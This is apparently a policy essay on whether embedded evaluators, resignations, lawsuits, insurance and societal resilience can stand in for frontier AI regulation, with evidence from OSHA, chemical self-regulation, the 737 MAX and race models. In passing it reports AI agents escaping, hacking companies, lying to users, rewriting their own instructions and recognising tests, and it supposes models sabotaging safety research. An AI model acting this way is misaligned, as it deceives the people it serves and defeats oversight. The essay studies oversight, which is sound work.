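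The assessment still had an effect outside the company, because a voluntary arrangement had made its findings public. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, which led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

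The last objection is the most serious, because hiring more people or moving offices would not resolve it. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic could end METR's access, although doing so after a critical report would be embarrassing and might invite the regulation it hoped to avoid. That deterrent would be weaker if there were no prospect of regulation.

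Funding could become a problem as evaluation work grows. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That would pay for far more testing than either the British or the American institute can afford at its present budget. However, Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

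#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme came a month later and is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. METR is to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

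Apollo Research has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has done so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations and safety documents |
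| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can evaluators disclose the limits on their work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Several of the worst failures of 2026 involved unreleased models, so the public would not learn about that kind of system from Transluce.

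Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators need to interview employees because employees can point out what the evaluators have missed. She also objected that no evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

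In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. But he argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the pledge. OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge, since it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but for now it has replaced a demanding promise with a more modest one. It can also end the programme quietly by not renewing the published pilots, which expire after a few weeks or months.

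### Staff who resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). Axios (2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). He said competition was pushing the companies on while their models became harder to monitor, and that models now routinely recognised when they were being tested.

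Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" in response to Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. Hubinger's reply is more relevant to restraint, because it shows that people can consider the danger very large and still help a company build more capable systems. Many of them presumably think it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than to leave it to others.

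By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, by Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The pause that had just ended supports OpenAI's reply. But Robinson's criticism matters to anyone who relies on the safety reports, because he was responsible for producing them.

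Public resignations can put pressure on companies. Altman promised access for outside evaluators four days after Coxon left, though the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own pledge had also given him reason to act. But each resignation removes a cautious person from the company, so this pressure weakens if most of the worried staff leave. Employees who stay can raise concerns with less personal risk where the law protects them from retaliation, as California's SB 53 does for staff who work on catastrophic risks. Repealing that law would therefore weaken pressure from employees, one of the private restraints that might otherwise remain after repeal.

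## Lawsuits, insurance and public defences as substitutes for regulation

Without laws specific to frontier AI, victims could still sue developers, insurers could still refuse to cover careless ones, and governments could still pay to make hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers harder to attack. If these protections are strong enough, removing AI regulation would reduce safety only slightly.

### How the threat of a lawsuit deters

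Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. A company that expects to pay in full will keep adding safeguards until the next one costs more than it saves in expected damages.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance, saving the company an average of $100 million a year in expected damages, so the company buys it. A second safeguard at the same price would only cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, saving $20 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it. This is also the best choice for society, because the second safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. The company can make the right choice without a regulator because it knows things about its own models that officials usually don't.

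But the calculation works only if the company expects to pay the whole $20 billion.

| Situation | Expected payment after an accident | Yearly saving from the first safeguard | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays in full | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| The company has only $4 billion | $4 billion | $20 million | No |
| Victims can prove the cause one time in five | $4 billion on average | $20 million | No |
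| Nobody is left to sue | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that such companies take too little care. Causation is likely to be hardest to prove when many AI agents from different developers interact. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for the resulting harm unless the law changes. The last row covers human extinction and a seizure of power after which no court could enforce a judgment.

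The table counts only damages, so it makes companies look more careless than they are. A bankrupt developer would also lose its future profits, which may be worth far more than its present assets. The prospect of losing them gives a company a reason to avoid accidents that would bankrupt it, but not to weigh the full harm to everyone else.

### Which harms the 2026 lawsuits reach

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Seven of the eight are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so opponents of the Trump administration are not the only ones suing AI companies. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

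The states say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Courts are fairly well suited to such claims because the harm has already happened to identifiable people, and a written conversation may show what the chatbot told them.

The suits also mention the agents that escaped over the summer. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of creating models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". But the states are suing under consumer protection laws, arguing that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. A company that had promised less about its testing would be harder to sue on that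 ground, even if its models were just as dangerous.

The eight states suing OpenAI want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A judge could therefore impose something close to regulation on one company. In a recent precedent, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. Those terms did not bind its competitors, though Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

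The Meta case also shows how slowly lawsuits work. Forty-two attorneys general sued the company in 2023, about three years before the settlement. That delay is bad for a social network and worse for frontier AI, because developers replace their models several times in three years. The allegations against OpenAI may already be partly out of date, since they may all concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

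California's separate suit over the Hugging Face hack is more relevant to the threat of losing control of AI, and it suggests that courts can deal with such an incident once it has harmed an outsider. These allegations are still unproven, so they show only which claims attorneys general think they can win. None of these claims would help if a model quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research, because no outsider would be harmed until much later.

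### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can restore some of the deterrence that bankruptcy removes. Suppose the law made the company with $4 billion buy insurance for the full $20 billion. With a 1% yearly chance of an accident, the premium would be about $200 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The first safeguard would halve the premium, saving $100 million, so the company would now buy that safeguard.

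This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and effective. If the insurer charges $200 million regardless, the company saves nothing by being careful, and it has less reason to take care than it had without insurance, when its own $4 billion was at stake. This weakening of incentives is called moral hazard, and Trout examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it.

Insurers can try to reduce risk by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting safety procedures, and refusing to cover companies that fall short. Car insurers also jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and helping customers hide information or avoid liability through box-ticking.

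Insurance can reduce harm overall only if companies are taking too little care for reasons that insurers can correct. Trout finds many such reasons in frontier AI. Safety research is expensive and competitors share the benefits, so each developer does too little of it. A disaster at one company would also damage the reputations of the others. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and they are competing for a market they expect to be enormous.

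Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't punish an unsafe product by switching to another one as customers can. One of the article's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The incidents of 2026 were less serious but similar in kind, so insurance could in principle apply when a developer loses control of a model internally.

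Insurers must also be able and willing to cover the risk, and for frontier AI they mostly are not. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build an insurance market and so speed up the use of AI. An insurer that wants faster adoption may still demand safeguards, but its priorities would differ from a safety regulator's.

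Trout proposes legally requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer could inspect all of them and pay for shared safety research. No developer could meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. The insurer would make some of the judgements that a regulator otherwise would, but the requirement would still be regulation, so it would not exist under a government that repealed every duty on developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI and could gain from compulsory cover, although that company did not fund the research.

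#### How much could a developer pay?

Trout had previously argued that the industry's main problem was that developers were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe, but was surprised to find that this mattered less than other incentives. The article tests whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money, if the disaster had not frightened off their investors. Both have grown considerably since, so the finding is probably stronger now for a loss of that size.

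However, a catastrophe could cost far more than the $20 billion limit on what insurers will cover. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of one million people would be a loss of $10 trillion. That is about nine times the $1.1 trillion that all American property and casualty insurers had available to absorb losses. No developer could pay full damages for a disaster of that size. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

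Trout replies that preventing large accidents should also prevent some existential ones, to the extent that they share causes. Trout adds that the government could insure against disasters too large for private insurers to cover, charging each developer according to its risk. Since nobody could collect on a policy against extinction, those premiums would in effect be a tax on risk. To set the tax, officials would have to estimate how dangerous each developer was, which is much of what a regulator does.

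Financial pressure may also be the wrong way to change AI companies' behaviour. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout uses the example to argue that other motives matter more than a company's inability to pay large damages. But if executives believe they are deciding the future of humanity, an insurance premium of a few hundred million dollars may not change their plans much either.

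### Defending society instead of restricting models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. Resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when attackers have those models.

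Kapoor and Narayanan made the case in more detail earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point out that governments can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent obstacle, and competitors can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore need ever wider powers, such as licences for new models and limits on open-weight ones, and a single cheaper training method could still defeat the effort.

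Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from computer security. When viruses and worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

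Public defences against biological weapons would act on the steps between a plan and an attack. An attacker with expert advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. These checks work whichever model the attacker used, even one that no frontier AI law covers. This matters because only 3% of AI tools for biological design had safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Of the 13 tools that one investigation classed as high-risk, eight were open-source.

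Screening has gaps, however. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attackers can split an order into fragments or use a supplier that does not screen, and that the physical barriers to an attack are weakening. Even if most suppliers screen voluntarily, a determined attacker will look for one that does not. Getting every supplier to screen probably takes a law, though one that binds DNA suppliers instead of AI developers.

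Defences may also arrive too slowly. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* notes that getting countermeasures to billions of people could take years, and therefore recommends delaying bad actors' access to the most dangerous abilities while defences improve. Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

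Most of these measures address misuse. They would help somewhat with loss of control, since a software fix that stops a criminal can also stop an escaped agent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an earlier paper with a similar approach, included loss of control to AI decision-makers among its cases. But patching hospital software and screening DNA orders would not stop a model from deceiving its developer or tampering with the training of its successor. By the time such a model met society's defences, it might be able to find weaknesses faster than people could fix them. Kapoor and his co-authors don't claim otherwise, because they treat model alignment as one part of a wider set of defences. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from misuse should give resilience much more weight than someone who mainly fears loss of control.

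### What the substitutes need from regulators

Victims can't sue over harm they don't know about, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for such incidents. California sued OpenAI over an attack that the company had disclosed voluntarily. A company that has seen this may decide that silence is safer, unless a law requires it to report. Published test results are also useful evidence in court, so repealing disclosure laws would weaken lawsuits.

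Insurers depend less on public disclosure because they can demand information as a condition of cover and hire private evaluators to check it. But serious accidents are rare, and one insurer's customers may not have enough of them for the insurer to learn which safeguards work. Incident reports from the whole industry would help the insurer set premiums.

People who defend hospitals and power grids need to know which new AI abilities are coming, and when. Suppose an open-weight model will match a frontier model's hacking skills four months after the frontier model is released, and a hospital system needs six months to fix its software. If the hospital system learns about those skills only at the release, it will be exposed for two months. A test that reveals them two months before the release would close that gap, provided that somebody tells the hospital system the result.

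Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that voluntary pre-deployment evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time, and that both sides of the debate support measures such as transparency and auditing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to invest in resilience, but alongside incident-reporting laws and at least $84 million a year for the American institute, about eight times its current budget. They note that much of the best information about automated AI research remains inside the companies, which don't have to disclose most of it.

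## Evidence from aviation, factories, chemicals, medicines and nuclear power

Economists have measured how oversight affected injuries, pollution and accidents in older industries, though nobody can count the AI catastrophes that regulation has prevented. Supporters of AI rules tend to cite aviation, which became extremely safe under strict certification, while opponents cite medicines and nuclear power, where caution may itself have caused deaths. The most useful studies compare firms that faced some form of oversight with similar firms that did not.

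### Random inspections of workplaces

Regulators usually inspect workplaces where something has already gone wrong. Injuries there would often fall anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California had assigned at random within dangerous industries.

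Researchers compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. They detected no change in sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival.

The comparison was not fully random. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the original draw, so they had to pick their comparison group from all the firms that inspectors had not visited. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms that the draw had selected. The Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates its evidence as "moderate", although injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

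The same researchers then studied a real lottery, run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports a smaller effect. Over about four years, workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. For those that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

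The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a higher estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. Part of the gap probably comes from the longer period, and part from how each analysis treats the comparison workplaces, 24% of which OSHA inspected later. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost it only about $1,400 on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one.

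### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's trade association required its roughly 180 members to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members said the approach lacked tough enforcement.

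King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Members were dirtier than other firms in their sectors when the programme began. They also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. That stricter method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the study, so it doesn't rule out that membership slowed improvement. Neither method found any sign that membership helped.

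The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so someone who looked only at the members' falling emissions might have credited Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures of this kind, and states that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing. This is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because the members may have been safer than average to begin with.

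Later studies found that the programme's effect depended on the kind of harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method in that paper, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

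If both results are right, one explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation may work when companies mainly need to learn from one another how to protect themselves, and fail when they would have to spend money to protect other people. If so, it is a poor defence against an AI catastrophe, because nearly all the victims would be outsiders.

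Membership also protected companies from one another's mistakes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm shrank once the firms had formed a self-regulatory body. A company could therefore gain from joining without becoming any safer. The White House Accord could have a similar effect if the public treats its six signatories as responsible because they signed.

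The industry made third-party certification compulsory for members in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a reason for caution about the Accord, which also relies on outside auditors and has no penalties.

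King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another. They cite research crediting the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave its assessments of a plant to the regulator, which inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

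Self-policing also seems to work better when companies commit to the government to do it. Toffel and Short studied a federal programme that encouraged companies to find and report their own violations. Plants that committed to it had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. Regulators also scrutinised those plants less, which frees inspectors for worse offenders but could make them slow to notice when a company stops keeping its commitment.

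### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer decide on its behalf whether many parts of the design meet its requirements. Most aviation authorities use this system, called delegated certification, because manufacturers have far more engineers who know the aircraft.

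The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not overcome the software's repeated commands.

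Boeing staff knew of a test result that might have changed the outcome. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing was not legally required to share it. In 2013 Boeing staff also decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training.

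In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. The report also describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. It calls this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but other inquiries found many of the same failures.

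The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded that delegating certification work does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of staff, and some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the design. They did not know enough about the MCAS flight control system to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had also changed MCAS from a fairly mild system into a much more aggressive one during development without updating all the certification documents.

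*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A company can therefore meet every requirement and still build something dangerous, particularly when the technology is newer than the rules.

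These inquiries can't show that the FAA's own engineers would have caught the problem if they had done all the work, or how many faults delegated certification had caught in other aircraft. The wider safety record was excellent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and counted one passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years. The FAA also still delegates certification work. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it restored Boeing's authority to certify individual new 737 MAX and 787 planes as fit to fly (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

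The failure is relevant to AI because outside testers of frontier models also depend on the developer for access and information. An AI safety institute with a few dozen staff could, like the FAA, be formally part of the process but unaware of the feature that mattered. A model that changes after its evaluation poses the same problem as MCAS did.

### When safety rules cost lives

After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell from about 40 to about 16. He found little evidence that the new drugs worked better than the old ones. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to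 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

Critics replied that drug introductions had started to fall before 1962 and had also declined in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) used Britain as a comparison because it had not passed the same law. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries during the 1960s, but about twice as steeply in the United States. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law slowed innovation, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. The law also can't be credited with keeping thalidomide off the American market, because an FDA reviewer had already done that using the agency's older power to demand proof of safety.

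Slower drug approval harms patients who would have benefited from earlier access, but they are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug. Delaying an AI model could cause similar hidden harm. That harm is separate from the threat the model poses, so a rule could make AI less useful and still make a catastrophe less likely.

Peltzman's study of cars, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), is more directly about risk. It examined the American rules of the 1960s that required seat belts and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths, and argued that drivers who felt safer had driven more dangerously. Economists now call this the Peltzman effect.

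Suppose seat belts cut the chance of dying in a crash by 20%, and drivers respond by having 10% more crashes. Their risk of death is then 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of what it was, a 12% reduction. Crashes would have to rise by 25% to cancel the whole benefit. Pedestrians, however, gain nothing from the belts and may face the full 10% increase. Peltzman found more pedestrian deaths in national figures over time, but not when he compared states.

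Leon Robertson, a researcher on road injuries, objected in 1977 that Peltzman's figures included vehicles the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on actual belt use in every state and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. Offsetting behaviour is possible, but the best-known example of it has not held up well. Whether AI companies respond to safety measures by taking more risks depends on the competition between them.

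Nuclear power shows a different danger, in which avoiding one risk pushes people towards a larger one. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, assuming fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more.

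Both figures depend on which energy source would have replaced nuclear power, and would be much lower if it were wind or solar. They measure the effects of doing without reactors, not of inspecting them. A country can have strict nuclear inspections and still run many reactors, as France does. The German case is therefore evidence against banning a technology without considering what will replace it, but it provides little evidence about testing or incident reporting.

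### What carries over to frontier AI

Oversight worked best in these industries when inspectors could see what was happening, had a clear measure of harm and could punish companies that ignored them. OSHA inspectors can enter a factory and issue fines, and injury records show whether conditions improved. Responsible Care lacked both outside inspectors and penalties for most of the period that researchers studied. The FAA could legally refuse a certificate but did not know enough to use that power well.

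These lessons about access and penalties should apply to AI because they concern how companies behave when safety costs money. They are reasons not to rely on the Accord alone, to give evaluators access to more than a developer chooses to show, and to set larger fines than California's.

The measured benefits don't carry over to the threat from advanced AI. A 9% fall in workplace injuries is mostly a fall in ordinary accidents, and inspectors already understand what causes those, such as unguarded saws. Nobody knows which training methods would let a much more capable model escape control. Elliott (2007) warned that even within the chemical industry, a safety system's effect on everyday injuries must be separated from its effect on catastrophic failures. An AI developer could likewise get better at preventing small break-ins while the chance of a disaster stayed the same or grew.

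Older industries also had many accidents to learn from. The higher estimate for Responsible Care implies that plants outside the programme had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants each year. At that rate, the 2,963 plants in the study would have had nearly 130 a year. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so the effect of even a successful inspection programme would be hard to detect. If ten developers together had 20 serious incidents a year and inspections prevented 9% of them, there would be about two fewer incidents, but chance alone commonly moves the total up or down by four or five. To detect a 9% effect with any confidence, researchers would need roughly a thousand incidents in an inspected group and another thousand in a comparison group.

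The escapes and break-ins of 2026 partly fill this gap, because they let developers and testers study loss of control at a small scale. But learning from accidents also requires surviving the first large one, so an authority that acted only after a second AI catastrophe would be of little use. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions and let the planes keep flying. It grounded them only after a second crash had killed another 157 people.

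Having few companies makes inspection easier. OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and has the resources to visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), so much of its success depends on choosing the right ones. Johnson and colleagues estimated that better choices could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A government could keep permanent inspectors at every leading AI developer for less than the cost of many small agencies. They would have difficulty deciding which of thousands of training runs and internal uses to examine. But with so few companies, the regulator may come to depend on them for expertise and information, as the FAA did with Boeing.

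Speed is the other large difference. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and waited almost five years. The largest version, the MAX 10, was approved only in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and its successor, Astra, in September. A review as long as Boeing's would have outlasted GPT-5.6's time as the company's best model, and detailed technical rules written for one model could be obsolete before they took effect. Duties that don't depend on a particular design, such as giving inspectors access and reporting incidents quickly, would stay useful for longer.

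## How competition between companies affects risk, and which rules slow it

No American or European law limits how fast a company may develop more capable AI. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but they kept competing. Economic models of racing help explain why companies don't slow down even when they want to, and which rules might change that.

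### Why each company goes too fast

Suppose one of three companies, each worth $500 billion, could gain $3 billion by working faster, mostly by taking customers from the other two. Working faster would also add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys all three. This added risk costs the faster company $2 billion on average, so speeding up is still profitable. But it also costs the two rivals a total of $4 billion on average. That $4 billion, plus whatever the public stands to lose, is a hazard externality, meaning a danger that one company's speed creates for others and that the company therefore ignores. If all three speed up, none gains customers from the others, and each takes on an expected loss of $6 billion.

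Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because if a team knows it is slightly behind, a little less caution might put it ahead. Publishing test results could therefore make a race worse. The effect is probably small for models already on sale, since rivals can test those themselves, but it could matter for unreleased models.

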